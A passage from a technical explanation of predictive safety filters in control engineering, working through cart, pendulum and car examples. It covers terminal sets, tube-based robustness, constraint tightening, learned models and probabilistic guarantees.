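If the terminal set is invariant, a longer horizon can enlarge the safe set but never shrink it, because the terminal controller can extend any N-step plan by one step. For the cart with the standstill set, each extra step raises the maximum speed the filter can handle by 1 metre per second. At N = 1, the filter can protect a cart moving at 1 metre per second up to p = 9.5. At N = 2, it can also protect one moving at 2 metres per second up to p = 8, and at N = 3, one moving at 3 metres per second up to p = 5.5.

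As N increases, the safe set approaches the set of all states from which permitted inputs can bring the system to X_f within the limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore describe their filter as an approximation of the largest admissible set. How close the approximation can get depends on the terminal set X_f. Suppose the cart could not reverse and X_f contained only standstill states up to p = 2. A cart standing at p = 5 would be safe, but the safe set would not include that state however long the horizon was.

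If the terminal set is not invariant, a longer horizon can leave some states without a plan. In the example with the terminal set at v = 1, the state p = 8 and v = 2 has a one-step plan, which is to brake and arrive at p = 9.5, but no two-step plan.

### Enlarging the terminal set from past plans

A longer horizon makes every optimization take more computation. The alternative is to enlarge the terminal set using states from valid plans the filter has already found. Each of these states has a known safe continuation, which is the rest of its plan. The 2018 paper by Wabersich and Zeilinger enlarges the terminal set this way during operation.

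The procedure can start from a terminal set that contains only one steady state, the origin. After each successful optimization, the filter stores the planned states. The new terminal set is the convex hull of all states stored so far, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

Wabersich and colleagues give the terminal controller for this set. Let z_j be the stored states, v_j the inputs planned at them, and z_j⁺ the states that follow them in their plans. A state in the hull has the form z = Σλ_j z_j, with weights λ_j that are not negative and add up to 1. The controller applies the same average of the inputs, v = Σλ_j v_j. For a linear model, the next state is then

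Az + Bv = Σλ_j(Az_j + Bv_j) = Σλ_j z_j⁺

This is again an average of stored states, so the system stays in the hull. Each plan ends with the system at the origin, where it remains.

The cart example shows how this certifies states that no plan has visited. Suppose one plan contained the state p = 8 and v = 2 with input −1, and another ended with the cart at rest at p = 10 with input 0. The state halfway between them is p = 9 and v = 1, and the average input is −0.5. Applying that input takes the cart to p = 9.75 and v = 0.5, which is halfway between the two successor states. A second input of −0.5 stops the cart at p = 10.

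This argument requires the sets X and U to be convex and the dynamics to be linear. If X or U is not convex, an average of permitted states or inputs may not be permitted. For example, if there is an obstacle between two stored plans, the convex hull of the stored states can contain states inside the obstacle. If the dynamics are not linear, the average input may not lead to the average of the next states. The stored states themselves remain safe without convexity, but they are isolated points, so a plan would have to end exactly on one of them.

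Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the enlargement in 2018 on their simulated mass with a spring and damper, this time with a horizon of N = 10. The terminal set grew as the filter ran, and after 115 time steps it covered a significant part of the state space. This system has only two state variables, so the result is little guide to how quickly the set would grow for a system with more. In the later car simulation by Wabersich and colleagues, with six state variables, the volume of the terminal set also increased over the learning episodes.

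Unlike the filter's full safe set, the hull is an explicit region that the computer can store, so a designer can also use it to give the learned controller the boundary's approximate location. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest doing this to stop the controller from repeatedly running into the boundary.

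## Allowing for a bounded model error

Suppose the cart's brakes deliver only 80% of the commanded deceleration, but the filter's model omits this fault. The cart is again at p = 6 with v = 2, the learned controller proposes +1, and the horizon is N = 3. The filter applies 0, as before, and the cart coasts to p = 8. The filter then commands −1, but the cart slows by only 0.8 metres per second, reaching p = 9.6 with a speed of 1.2 instead of 9.5 with a speed of 1. From there the filter finds no plan, because even with fully working brakes the cart would reach 10.3 in the next second. The stored plan contains one more −1, which takes the cart to 10.4, still moving at 0.4 metres per second. A further command of −0.5 stops it at p = 10.6.

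With N = 4, a filter that plans for the weaker brakes immediately commands −0.25. Its plan continues with −1, −1 and −0.25, and the cart stops at exactly 10. The extra step matters because weaker brakes take longer to stop the cart. With N = 3, the last two steps could remove only 1.6 of the 2 metres per second, so the filter would have to command −0.5 immediately, and the cart would stop at 9.4.

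The cart has only one worst case, so planning for it is easy. If the brakes turn out to be better than 80%, the cart stops sooner. A drone in gusty wind has no single worst case, since each gust can push it in a different direction. Its filter needs a plan that respects the limits for every possible sequence of gusts, and there are too many to check one by one.

### A tube around the plan

For linear systems, Wabersich and Zeilinger describe the machine by

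x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w

where w is the model error in one time step. The filter does not know w in advance, but the designer knows a bounded set W that always contains it. The error can come from outside, like wind, or from the model itself. A nonlinear machine also fits this description if, at every permitted state and input, the difference between its true next state and Ax + Bu lies in W.

The weak brakes can also be treated as a bounded model error. When the filter commands −1, the cart ends the step 0.2 m/s too fast and 0.1 m too far along. Gentler braking causes proportionally smaller errors. The error set W therefore contains every pair of position and speed errors (0.5s, s) with s between 0 and 0.2.

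The filter plans with a copy of the system that has no error. Its state is z, its input is v, and it follows z⁺ = Az + Bv. The real state differs from the planned one by e = x − z, and a feedback matrix K pushes the real state back toward the plan:

u = v + K(x − z)

Subtracting the planned motion from the real one gives

e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w

The plan no longer appears in this equation, so the designer can calculate once, before the machine runs, how large e can become under any plan.

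Without feedback, the errors accumulate. A cart that is 0.2 metres per second too fast gets further ahead of its plan every second. If K makes the error shrink to zero when w is zero, the designer can find a robust invariant error set Ω, for which (A + BK)e + w lies in Ω whenever e lies in Ω and w lies in W. If the error between the machine's state and its plan starts in Ω, it stays there. Placing a copy of Ω around each planned state gives the tube, a band that contains the real trajectory whatever values w takes in W.

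For the cart, we can reuse the feedback K = (−1, −1.5) from its terminal ellipse. With this K, an error (0.5s, s) becomes (0.5s, −s) one second later and vanishes the second after that. The deviation at any moment therefore consists of the latest error and what remains of the one before it:

e = (0.5s₁ + 0.5s₂, s₁ − s₂), with s₁ and s₂ between 0 and 0.2

The real cart is never more than 0.2 m ahead of its plan, and its speed differs from the planned speed by at most 0.2 m/s.

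Constraint tightening leaves room in the plan for these deviations. Planned states must lie in X ⊖ Ω, the set of z for which z + e is in X for every e in Ω. Planned inputs must lie in U ⊖ KΩ, where KΩ is the set of corrections the feedback might add. For the cart, the planned position may not exceed 9.8. The correction Ke equals −2s₁ + s₂, which lies between −0.4 and 0.2, so planned inputs must lie between −0.6 and 0.8.

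At p = 6 and v = 2, with N = 4 and a proposal of +1, the tube filter applies about −0.47, whereas the filter whose model includes the weak brakes applied −0.25. The tube filter brakes harder because its model has less information about the error, so it must allow for a large error at any step, even when the cart is not braking.

### The complete 2018 problem

With Ω in hand, Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter for linear systems solves the following problem at each time step, where ũ is the input that the machine will receive:

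minimize ‖u_L − ũ‖ over v_0, …, v_(N−1), z_0, …, z_N and ũ

subject to

z_(i+1) = Az_i + Bv_i for i = 0, …, N−1

z_i in X ⊖ Ω and v_i in U ⊖ KΩ for i = 0, …, N−1

z_N in X_f ⊖ Ω

x(k) − z_0 in Ω

ũ = v_0 + K(x(k) − z_0)

With a bounded model error, the filter can choose any starting point z_0 for the plan, as long as the measured state lies within Ω of z_0. In the exact-model problem, the plan had to start at the measured state.

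The cart shows why this freedom is necessary. Suppose the first plan starts at the measured state and the filter applies −0.47. The plan predicts that the cart will be at p = 7.77 with a speed of 1.53. Because of the weak brakes, the real cart arrives at 7.81 with a speed of 1.63. A new plan that had to start there would fail, because even with the hardest braking a plan may use, −0.6, it would reach 9.87 two seconds later, past the limit of 9.8 for planned positions. But the rest of the old plan, which starts at 7.77, is still valid, and the real cart is within Ω of that starting state. The next planned input is −0.6, the feedback adds about −0.19 for the excess position and speed, and the command becomes −0.79.

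The general proof works the same way. Since the error set is invariant, whatever w was, the next real state lies within Ω of z_1*, the second state of the old plan. The shifted plan can therefore start at z_1*. If the terminal controller keeps planned states in X_f ⊖ Ω with inputs from U ⊖ KΩ, it can supply the missing last step, and the problem has a solution at every later time step.

If the terminal set is safe but not invariant, the filter again falls back on its stored plan. With model error, replaying the stored inputs is not enough, as we saw when the cart rolled past 10. The algorithm therefore applies v_i* + K(x − z_i*), so that feedback keeps correcting the machine until it reaches the terminal set.

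### Computing the error set from samples

A designer who knows W can compute Ω with standard methods. Often W is unknown, so Wabersich and Zeilinger also give a way to obtain Ω directly from measurements. Each measurement consists of a state x_i, an input u_i and the next state y_i, and yields one sample of the model error:

w_i = y_i − Ax_i − Bu_i

The designer chooses K first and then looks for the smallest ellipsoid Ω = {e : eᵀPe ≤ 1} that none of the sampled errors can push the deviation out of. With A_K = A + BK, the condition for sample w_i is

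(A_K e + w_i)ᵀP(A_K e + w_i) ≤ τeᵀPe + 1 − τ for all e

where τ is a positive number. If e lies in Ω, the right-hand side is at most 1, so the next deviation also lies in Ω. For a fixed τ, the condition is a linear matrix inequality in P, the same kind of constraint that Tearle and colleagues used for their terminal set. The program imposes one such inequality per sample and maximizes log det P, which makes the volume of the ellipsoid as small as possible. A smaller Ω means less tightening and a larger safe set.

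No finite number of samples can reveal every error that might occur. Scenario optimization, the theory behind this method, therefore makes a statement with two probabilities in it. Let M be the number of samples, n the number of state variables, and m = (n² + n)/2 + 1. For any level q, the confidence is at least

1 − Σ C(M, i) qⁱ(1 − q)^(M−i), summed over i = 0, …, m − 1

that a new error violates the condition with probability at most q. Here C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of M. The level q describes the next error, while the confidence allows for the chance that the samples happened to be unrepresentative.

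The statement covers a single new error, drawn in the same way as the samples. A new error occurs at every step of a run, so a small q per step can still add up to a considerable chance of at least one violation. A learned controller may also take the machine to states that were rare in the experiment, where the model may be less accurate. However, an error that violates the condition can push the machine out of the tube only if the deviation is already near the edge of Ω.

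Wabersich and Zeilinger used this method in their N = 20 simulation of a mass with a spring and damper. The mass, spring and damper values in the filter's model were 20% off. From 600 random measurements of the true system, they computed an ellipsoid that they report satisfies the condition for all possible errors "with probability 0.97". They do not specify whether this figure is 1 − q or the confidence. If it is 1 − q, then q is 0.03 and the formula gives a confidence above 99.99%. If it is the confidence, then q is about 0.014.

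Even with this wrong model, the filter intervened only near the edge of the safe set, but that set was smaller than it would have been with an exact model. The published P and K imply deviations of up to 0.15 in position and 0.29 in speed, and corrections of up to 1.39 in the input. To leave room for these, the plan had to keep the speed between about −0.11 and 0.71, rather than the real limits of −0.4 and 1, and the input within about ±1.11, rather than ±2.5. A 20% error in three parameters thus removed more than half of the force available for planning, in a system with only two state variables.

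### Limits that tighten along the plan

In a nonlinear system, subtracting the planned motion from the real one does not remove the plan from the equation, because the growth of a deviation depends on where the machine is. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore use a different kind of tightening for their nonlinear filter. Each plan starts at the measured state, where there is no deviation yet, and the limits become stricter with every predicted step. If we scale each limit so that it reads a·x ≤ 1, the planned state at step i must satisfy a·x_i ≤ 1 − ε_i, with

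ε_i = ε(1 − r^(i/2))/(1 − r^(1/2))

The same factor applies to the input limits, and ε_N applies to the terminal set. The formula gives ε_0 = 0 and ε_1 = ε, and the step from i to i + 1 adds r^(i/2)ε.

The number r, between 0 and 1, describes how fast the machine can return to a planned trajectory. Wabersich and Zeilinger assume that some controller can steer the machine back toward the plan, so that V, a measure of the squared distance between the real state and the plan, shrinks in each step to at most r times its previous value. The distance then shrinks roughly by the factor r^(1/2). If r is close to 0, the machine can correct a deviation almost at once and the limits stop tightening after the first step, whereas if r is close to 1, corrections are slow and the limits keep tightening. The designer needs to know that such a controller exists, but the filter never uses it and instead corrects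 deviations by planning again from each newly measured state.

The proof uses the controller to show that a new plan exists. After one step, the machine is slightly off the old plan. Suppose this deviation uses up at most ε of any limit. If the controller steers back toward the old plan, then i steps later the deviation uses up at most r^(i/2)ε. The old plan satisfied the limit 1 − ε_(i+1) at that point, which was i + 1 steps ahead when the plan was made. The new plan has to satisfy only 1 − ε_i. The difference between the two limits is r^(i/2)ε, so the new plan satisfies its limits. It is one step shorter than the old one, so the algorithm can always fall back on the shrinking horizon.

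The model error that the filter can tolerate is proportional to ε. A designer who expects larger errors must choose a larger ε, which makes the limits tighten faster. The table shows how much of each limit is lost for ε = 0.02 and the two values of r that Wabersich and Zeilinger used for their pendulum.

| Step i | Tightening for r = 0.99 | Tightening for r = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
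| 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 38% | 40% |
| 50 | 89% | 99% |
| 58 | 101% | 114% |

The first version of their paper used r = 0.99 and a horizon of N = 20. The terminal set, which reached 30 degrees to either side of straight down, shrank by 38% to just under 19 degrees. From step 58 on, the tightening exceeds 100%, so the magnitude of the angle would have to be less than a negative number. A filter with N = 58 or more would therefore never find a plan.

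In the later version, with r = 0.999 and N = 50, the limits had nearly closed by the end of the plan. Every plan had to end within 0.4 degrees of straight down and nearly at rest, and with N = 51 the terminal set would have been empty. This follows from how Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest choosing ε. Their cautious starting value of about 1/N, which is 0.02 for N = 50, keeps the limits from closing before the plan ends.

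With an exact model and an invariant terminal set, a longer horizon can only enlarge the safe set. When the constraints get tighter with each predicted step, a longer horizon gives the machine more time to reach the terminal set but also makes that set smaller. A designer can compensate by reducing ε, but the filter then tolerates less model error.

The theorem guarantees that for any ε there is some model error small enough to be safe. The formula for that error contains constants that are hard to compute for a real machine, so Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the values by experiment. In the procedure from their first version, the designer simulates the filter with many randomly drawn starting states and model parameters, and reduces the permitted error until every run stays within the tightened limits. The guarantee for a filter tuned this way has the form given by the theorem, but its numbers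 are based on simulations.

Their theorem also covers error bounds that vary with the state, which a filter can learn from data.

### Choosing the feedback together with the plan

A filter with a fixed K must reserve the same amount of input for corrections at every planned step. The cart's filter held back 0.4 of its braking each time, although a gentler correction might have been enough at some steps. In *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis*, Leeman, Köhler and colleagues (2022) argue that feedback fixed in advance often makes predictive safety filters overly cautious. Their filter for linear systems recomputes the feedback along with the plan at every time step.

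Optimizing the feedback matrices directly is difficult. A deviation that passes through several steps of feedback depends on products of these matrices, so the problem is not convex. System level synthesis avoids the products by changing the unknowns. Instead of the feedback, the optimizer chooses the effect that each disturbance will have. Let Φ_x(i, j) be the matrix that turns the disturbance w_j at step j into the resulting deviation of the state at step i, and Φ_u(i, j) the matrix that turns it into the correction of the input at step i. If the disturbance enters the system as B_w w_j, these matrices must satisfy

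Φ_x(j+1, j) = B_w

Φ_x(i+1, j) = AΦ_x(i, j) + BΦ_u(i, j) for i > j

The first equation gives the deviation that the disturbance causes immediately. The second describes how that deviation then evolves under the system's own dynamics, with the correction as input. Both equations are linear in the unknown matrices. Once the optimizer has found matrices that satisfy them, matrix algebra gives the feedback. This feedback can use all deviations since the start of the plan, whereas the fixed K uses only the latest one.

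The tightening also becomes part of the optimization. Suppose each component of w_j lies between −1 and 1. A limit a·x ≤ b then becomes, at step i of the plan,

a·z_i + Σ ‖aΦ_x(i, j)‖₁ ≤ b, summed over j = 0, …, i − 1

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The sum is the largest amount by which the disturbances up to that step can push the state toward the limit. It is exact for the chosen feedback, so the filter gives up no more room than that feedback requires. The input limits and the terminal set receive the same treatment. The objective is still the squared distance between the proposed and the applied input, and the whole problem is still a quadratic program.

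The optimizer can now choose strong feedback corrections near a position limit to keep the tube narrow. Where the plan itself needs most of the available input, it can use weak corrections instead, which makes the tube wider.

Leeman and colleagues compared their filter with the 2018 one in a simulation with the cart's matrices A and B. Inputs could range from −3 to 3, position and speed from −5 to 5, and a disturbance could change each of the two states by up to 0.3 in every step. With N = 10, the new filter's safe set was almost identical to the largest robust control invariant set, the largest safe set any filter could have under these disturbances. The 2018 filter's safe set was much smaller. The new filter also needed smaller changes to the input when the learned controller proposed the worst possible one. The comparison covers one two-state system and one choice of K for the 2018 filter,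 taken from a design that heavily penalized strong inputs. A different K might have narrowed the gap.

The new filter has to solve a larger optimization problem. In this example, a filter with fixed feedback optimizes 10 planned inputs. The new filter also optimizes how each input responds to each earlier disturbance, which adds 90 variables. The number of added variables grows with the square of the horizon, while the number of planned inputs grows linearly.

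Leeman and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more computation but give no times. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) reports times for nonlinear systems. A robust predictive controller that optimized the plan and the feedback together took 5.2 seconds per step on average and 42 seconds at worst. A cart with one-second steps could not wait that long for a braking command. The paper's learned safety filter averaged 0.14 seconds on the same computer. *Fast System Level Synthesis* (2024) reduces the computation with Riccati recursions, which work through the horizon one step at a time instead of treating the problem as a single large block.

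Leeman and colleagues also propose a version that does the optimization before the machine runs. A single linear program finds the largest box of states from which a backup controller can bring the system back into the box within N steps, whatever the disturbances, without breaking a limit. During operation, the filter applies the proposed input if it is permitted and certain to keep the next state in the box. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. This takes only a few arithmetic operations per step. The safe set is smaller than with full optimization, though in the simulation the box still included states that the 2018 filter could not protect. Interventions can also be more frequent and more abrupt, because this version does not look for the safe input closest to the proposal.

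## Learning the model and its error from data

A filter that allows for bounded model error needs a model and a set that contains every possible model error. If these cannot be derived from physics, they have to come from measurements. A model fitted to measurements is usually accurate near the measured states and inputs, and less accurate elsewhere.

Suppose the cart's motor and brakes deliver an unknown fraction θ of the commanded acceleration u. After a few trial runs, the designer estimates θ = 0.8 and is 95% sure that the true value is within 0.1 of that. The predicted speed one step ahead can then be wrong by up to 0.1|u|, which is 0.1 m/s for a command of −1, 0.02 m/s for a command of −0.2, and zero when the cart coasts. A single bound that covers every command has to be 0.1 m/s, so the filter keeps that much margin even when the plan is to coast.

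### Planning only where the model is accurate

Wabersich and Zeilinger replace the single bound in their nonlinear filter with a confidence map, which assigns a set E(x, u) of possible model errors to each state x and input u. The probability that the true error lies in this set at every time step, for every state and input, must be at least a chosen value p. For the cart's speed, E(x, u) is the interval from −0.1|u| to 0.1|u|, with p = 0.95.

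The designer also chooses γ, the largest model error that the constraint tightening can absorb. The filter then adds one condition to its planning problem:

E(x_i, u_i) ⊆ {w : ‖w‖ ≤ γ(1 − ε_i)} for i = 0, …, N−1

Here ε_i is the fraction by which the filter tightens all limits i steps ahead. The condition keeps the plan among states and inputs for which the model is accurate enough. The designer does not have to compute this region, a difficult calculation that would have to be repeated after every model update.

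With γ = 0.05, the cart's plans can use accelerations of at most 0.5 in either direction, and slightly less at later steps. The cart then needs about 5 m to stop from 2 m/s instead of 2.6 m, so its safe set is smaller. More data relaxes the condition. Once the designer knows θ to within 0.04, the filter can plan full braking at every step where ε_i is at most 20%.

One way to build a confidence map is Bayesian regression. The designer writes the dynamics as f(x, u; θ) with unknown parameters θ, starts from a probability distribution over θ and updates it with the measurements. Let C be a region that contains the true parameters with probability p, and let θ̄ be the estimate used for planning. The map is then

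E(x, u) = {f(x, u; θ) − f(x, u; θ̄) : θ in C}

If C contains the true parameters, the map is correct at all states, inputs and times, so the probability p applies once to the whole run. This holds only if the formula f describes the machine exactly for some value of θ.

Gaussian process regression predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state without needing such a formula. The standard deviation is small near the data and larger elsewhere. To turn it into an error bound, the designer must assume a limit on how strongly the true dynamics can vary. This limit is a bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions that the chosen regression method defines. The measurements alone cannot prove that the limit is correct.

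### What the theorem guarantees

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the filter keeps the machine within its limits with probability at least p, whatever the learned controller proposes. This holds if a first plan exists, the permitted error γ is small enough for the chosen tightening, and the machine can correct small deviations from a plan.

The proof uses the probability only once. With probability at least p, the confidence map is correct throughout the run. Every error is then small enough for the tightening to absorb, so the machine always has a safe plan, by the same argument as in the case of bounded errors.

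In the first version of the paper, the guarantee covers all future time steps. In the journal version, Wabersich and Zeilinger state it for a task of finite length, though they note that the length can go to infinity. The confidence map then has to be correct for the whole task.

The journal version also adds the condition that the confidence map must change slowly between neighbouring states and inputs, relative to the tightening ε. After each step, the new plan passes through slightly different states and inputs from the old one, and the error sets there may be larger. The distance between the plans is proportional to γ, but so is the filter's margin for larger error sets, so reducing γ does not help if the map changes too quickly.

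If the model is very uncertain, the condition on E can rule out every plan from the starting state. In this case, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest a longer horizon or a lower p. A lower p makes the error sets smaller and lets the learned controller explore further, but raises the risk of violating a constraint. The two researchers suggest a designer might accept this risk during a short learning phase and raise p for long-term operation.

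### The pendulum swing-up

In the first version, Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on the simulated pendulum with the 185-degree limit, which let the pendulum swing only 5 degrees past upright. The motor could not lift the pendulum directly, because its maximum torque was 0.6 newton-metres and holding the pendulum horizontal takes about 0.74.

The learned controller applied full torque in one direction, then switched to full torque in the other. It learned when to switch by random search over episodes of 70 steps, or 3.5 seconds. The filter's horizon of N = 20 steps covered one second. Its model came from Bayesian regression with nine terms: the first, third and fifth powers of the angle, the angular speed and the torque. The model started with only a few measurements, all from around the hanging position, and was updated with new measurements after each episode.

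The condition on the confidence map was easy to compute. The predicted standard deviations of the next angle (in radians) and the next angular speed (in radians per second) had to add up to at most 0.02.

After 8 episodes, or about 30 seconds of operation, the pendulum reached the upright position without having violated a constraint. The filter intervened less often as the model became more accurate. Without the filter, the same learning method violated the constraints.

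This is evidence that the mechanism works, but it does not test the probability in the theorem, because eight episodes are too few and the condition uses only one standard deviation, which a Gaussian error exceeds about a third of the time. The nine terms also cannot reproduce the pendulum's dynamics exactly, since the torque from gravity depends on the sine of the angle.

The journal version contains a different swing-up test, with an upper limit of 190 degrees, N = 50 and p = 0.95. This time the model included the sine, so it could match the simulated pendulum exactly. A filter based on only ten measurements near the hanging position kept the motion cautious through 120 learning episodes. Wabersich and Zeilinger then refined the model with the 18,000 samples from these episodes, and the pendulum completed the swing-up.

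In this test, the filter used error sets about 2.4 standard deviations wide, which cover 95% of the errors at any one state and input. The theorem requires sets that are correct for all states and inputs at once. By the same statistics, 3.9 standard deviations would be enough to cover all eight of the model's unknown parameters together. The test therefore does not establish a 95% guarantee for a whole run.

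### Noise without a bound

Many statistical models assume Gaussian noise, which has no upper bound. Very large disturbances are unlikely but possible, so no filter can guarantee that a machine stays within its limits under all of them. In 2019, Wabersich and colleagues therefore introduced probabilistic MPSC, which replaces the strict limits with chance constraints. At each time step k, the machine must satisfy

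Pr(x(k) in X) ≥ p_x and Pr(u(k) in U) ≥ p_u

Their model is linear with two kinds of error:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w_θ + w_s

The parameter error w_θ arises because the estimates of A and B are slightly wrong. It depends on the state and the input and can push in the same direction at every step. The noise w_s is drawn independently at each step from a known distribution.

The filter uses a plan with feedback, as in the tube method for bounded errors, so the machine's deviation from the plan is the sum of two parts:

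e_θ⁺ = (A + BK)e_θ + w_θ

e_s⁺ = (A + BK)e_s + w_s

Wabersich and colleagues treat the first part, e_θ, as a worst case. Bayesian regression gives a bounded set that contains w_θ at all times with probability p_θ, and from this they compute an invariant set for e_θ. For the second part, e_s, they compute a set that contains it with probability at least p_s at any given step. The tube consists of all sums of one element from each set. Because they treat the two errors as independent, the tube contains the total deviation with probability at least p_θ p_s at each step. To reach 98%, a designer could set both probabilities to 99%, since 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.

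For example, suppose the cart's brakes work perfectly, but gusts of wind change its speed by a random amount s at each step and its position by 0.5s, where s is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. With the feedback K = (−1, −1.5), each gust affects the cart for only two steps, and the position error is 0.5(s₁ + s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the last two gusts. This error has a standard deviation of 0.07 m. If the planned positions stay at or below 9.85, then at each step the cart has a 98% probability of being within the limit of 10.

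Correcting for the same gusts uses much of the input range. The feedback correction, −2s₁ + s₂, has a standard deviation of 0.22, so the planned inputs must stay within about ±0.48 for the total input to stay between −1 and 1 with a probability of 98%.

### How the filter keeps finding plans

The 2018 filter for linear systems can start its plan at any state z_0 whose tube contains the measured state. With unbounded noise, a single large disturbance can push the system so far that no permitted z_0 meets this condition, and the planning problem then has no solution.

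Probabilistic MPSC avoids this by starting each plan at a simulated state z(k). This state begins at the machine's initial state and then follows the model without any error:

z(k+1) = Az(k) + Bv_0*

where v_0* is the first input of the plan at step k. The measured state does not appear in any constraint of the planning problem, so the noise cannot make the problem infeasible. Shifting the old plan by one step always gives a valid new plan, just as it does with an exact model.

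As in the 2018 filter, the measured state still affects the applied input through the feedback term K(x − z).

Suppose a rare gust pushes the cart past 10 while the simulated cart is still at 9.8. The filter keeps planning from 9.8, and the feedback pulls the real cart back toward the simulated one. If the filter planned from the measured position instead, it would be unable to find a plan.

The chance constraint on the input is a problem for real actuators because, in the remaining 2% of cases, the formula can give an input larger than the motor can deliver. The motor then applies its maximum, and the deviation no longer follows the linear equation that Wabersich and colleagues used to compute the probabilities.

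### The simulated car

Wabersich and colleagues tested probabilistic MPSC on a simulated car that learned to follow a winding path on a narrow road. The car had six state variables and had to stay within 1 m of the centre line. The filter planned 30 steps of 0.1 s ahead, and its tube was designed to contain the deviation with 98% probability. Both the model and the tube came from 30 seconds of driving data.

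To allow for the errors, the planned position had to stay within 0.87 m of the centre line. The filter tightened the limits on planned acceleration more strongly, from between −6 and 2 m/s² to between −4.97 and 0.44 m/s². The plan could therefore include braking almost as hard as before, but very little speeding up. More measurements reduce the parameter error and therefore the tightening.

The learned controller was a linear feedback law, and an optimization method adjusted its parameters after each episode. The car often left the road without the filter. With it, the car stayed on the road in all 30 episodes that Wabersich and colleagues show.

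At 60 steps per episode, this amounts to about 1,800 steps. A violation rate of 2% would have allowed up to 36 steps off the road, and there were none. The tube may have been larger than necessary, or the car may have spent little time near the tightened limits. The 98% is also a design value that isn't proven for this car, because Wabersich and colleagues derived their regression method for linear systems and the simulated car has nonlinear dynamics.

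### From one step to a whole run

A 98% chance of staying on the road at each step gives much less assurance about a whole run. If the car had an independent 2% chance of leaving the road at each of 60 steps, it would complete the episode without a violation only about 30% of the time. The chance constraints allow this, and they also allow the case where no run has more than one violation, in which a violation within 50 steps would be certain.

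A designer who wants the constraints to hold with 98% probability over the whole run can divide the permitted 2% by the number of steps and use the result as the limit on the probability of violation at each step. The probability of at least one violation during the run is then at most 2%, whether or not violations at different steps are independent. The table shows the position margin the cart needs in the gust example.

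| What should hold with 98% probability | Permitted chance of violation per step | Margin before the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any single step | 2% | 0.15 m |
| A run of 60 steps | 0.033% | 0.24 m |
| A run of 3,600 steps (one hour) | 0.00056% | 0.31 m |

The margin grows slowly because large values of a Gaussian variable are very rare. It would grow faster for noise with more frequent extreme values. If the designer knows only the variance of the noise, the bound that Wabersich and colleagues use makes the margin grow with the square root of the number of steps. The cart would then need a margin about 60 times as large for an hour as for a single step.

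If X is bounded and the noise is Gaussian in every direction, no margin can keep the machine within X forever. At each step, the noise has at least some small, fixed chance of pushing the machine out, so a violation eventually becomes certain. The nonlinear filter can offer a guarantee for all time because it assumes dynamics without random noise and is uncertain only about parameters that do not change, so a longer run adds no risk. In probabilistic MPSC, too, the risk from parameter error does not grow with time, but the risk from noise does.

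### Discarding parameters that contradict the data

If the noise has a known bound, a filter can learn during operation without relying on probabilities. Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, use set-membership estimation, which keeps every parameter value that could explain the measurements and discards the rest. Their model is

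x⁺ = A(θ)x + B(θ)u + w

where w lies in a known bounded set W and the true parameters lie in a known starting set Θ_0. After each step, the filter computes the error that each parameter value would imply. If this error is outside W, the value cannot be the true one:

Θ_k = {θ in Θ_(k−1) : x(k) − A(θ)x(k−1) − B(θ)u(k−1) in W}

Suppose the cart's motor and brakes deliver a fraction θ between 0.5 and 1 of the command, and other disturbances change its speed by at most 0.05 m/s per step. The filter commands −1 and the speed drops by 0.78 m/s, so θ must lie between 0.73 and 0.83. At the next step, the filter commands −0.5 and the speed drops by 0.43 m/s. This measurement alone puts θ between 0.76 and 0.96, and combining it with the first narrows the range to between 0.76 and 0.83. A step with a command of zero would not have narrowed the range.

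The filter looks for a tube that respects the limits for every θ in Θ_k and every w in W. Since Θ_k can only shrink, a plan that works for all its parameters still works after an update, so the safe set never gets smaller. In the cart example, ignoring the other disturbances, the filter must at first allow 4 m to stop from 2 m/s. After the two measurements, it needs only about 2.7 m.

By the same argument, the filter can update the model at any time. The backup plan stored at an earlier step remains valid because it allowed for more parameter values than are now possible. This does not automatically hold for parameter regions from Bayesian regression, since new data can shift such a region as well as shrink it. Didier and colleagues suggest accepting a new region only if it lies inside the old one.

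Each measurement can add new boundaries to Θ_k, which would make the planning problem keep growing. Didier and colleagues describe simpler versions that fix the shape of the set, for example as a box, and update only its position and size. Their tube also has a fixed shape, but the optimizer sets its position and size at every planned step, and the problem remains a quadratic program.

Didier and colleagues tested the filter on simulated chains of three and eight masses connected by springs and dampers. Each mass has a position and a speed, so the chains have 6 and 16 state variables. The stiffness of each spring was unknown but lay between 0.05 and 0.25. The table gives the safe set's volume as a share of the volume within the state limits, calculated from the volumes they report.

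| Filter | Three masses | Eight masses |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 filter for linear systems | 38% | no result |
| Adaptive filter at the start | 62% | 24% |
| Adaptive filter after 30 s of learning | 75% | 48% |
| The same with an enlarged terminal set | 79% | 53% |

The adaptive filter had a larger safe set than the 2018 filter even before it had learned anything. The 2018 filter has to treat the unknown stiffness as an outside disturbance and allow for its largest possible effect at every step. With eight masses, the set of possible disturbances was so complex that Didier and colleagues could not compute the invariant set the 2018 filter needs.

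Learning increased the volume by 21% for three masses and 100% for eight. The improvement for eight masses is more modest than the 100% suggests, because small increases in many directions multiply. With eight masses the set has 16 dimensions, so growing by 4.4% in every direction would double its volume. For three masses, growing by 3.2% in every direction would produce the 21% increase.

### Neural networks as the model

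Bayesian regression needs a suitable formula, and Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data. Deep reinforcement learning often uses a probabilistic ensemble instead, which is a group of neural networks that each predict the next state and the size of the random noise. Their predictions tend to agree where there is plenty of data and differ elsewhere.

A planner can easily exploit errors in such a model because it searches for any input sequence that appears to satisfy the constraints. Where data is sparse, it may find one only because the model is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* attributes frequent failures of earlier neural network filters to this problem. The 2026 paper's filter, UPSi, adds a condition similar to the one on the confidence map.

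For a single state variable, let a be the noise variance that the ensemble predicts and b the variance of the networks' predictions around their combined prediction. UPSi computes

g = a/(a + b)

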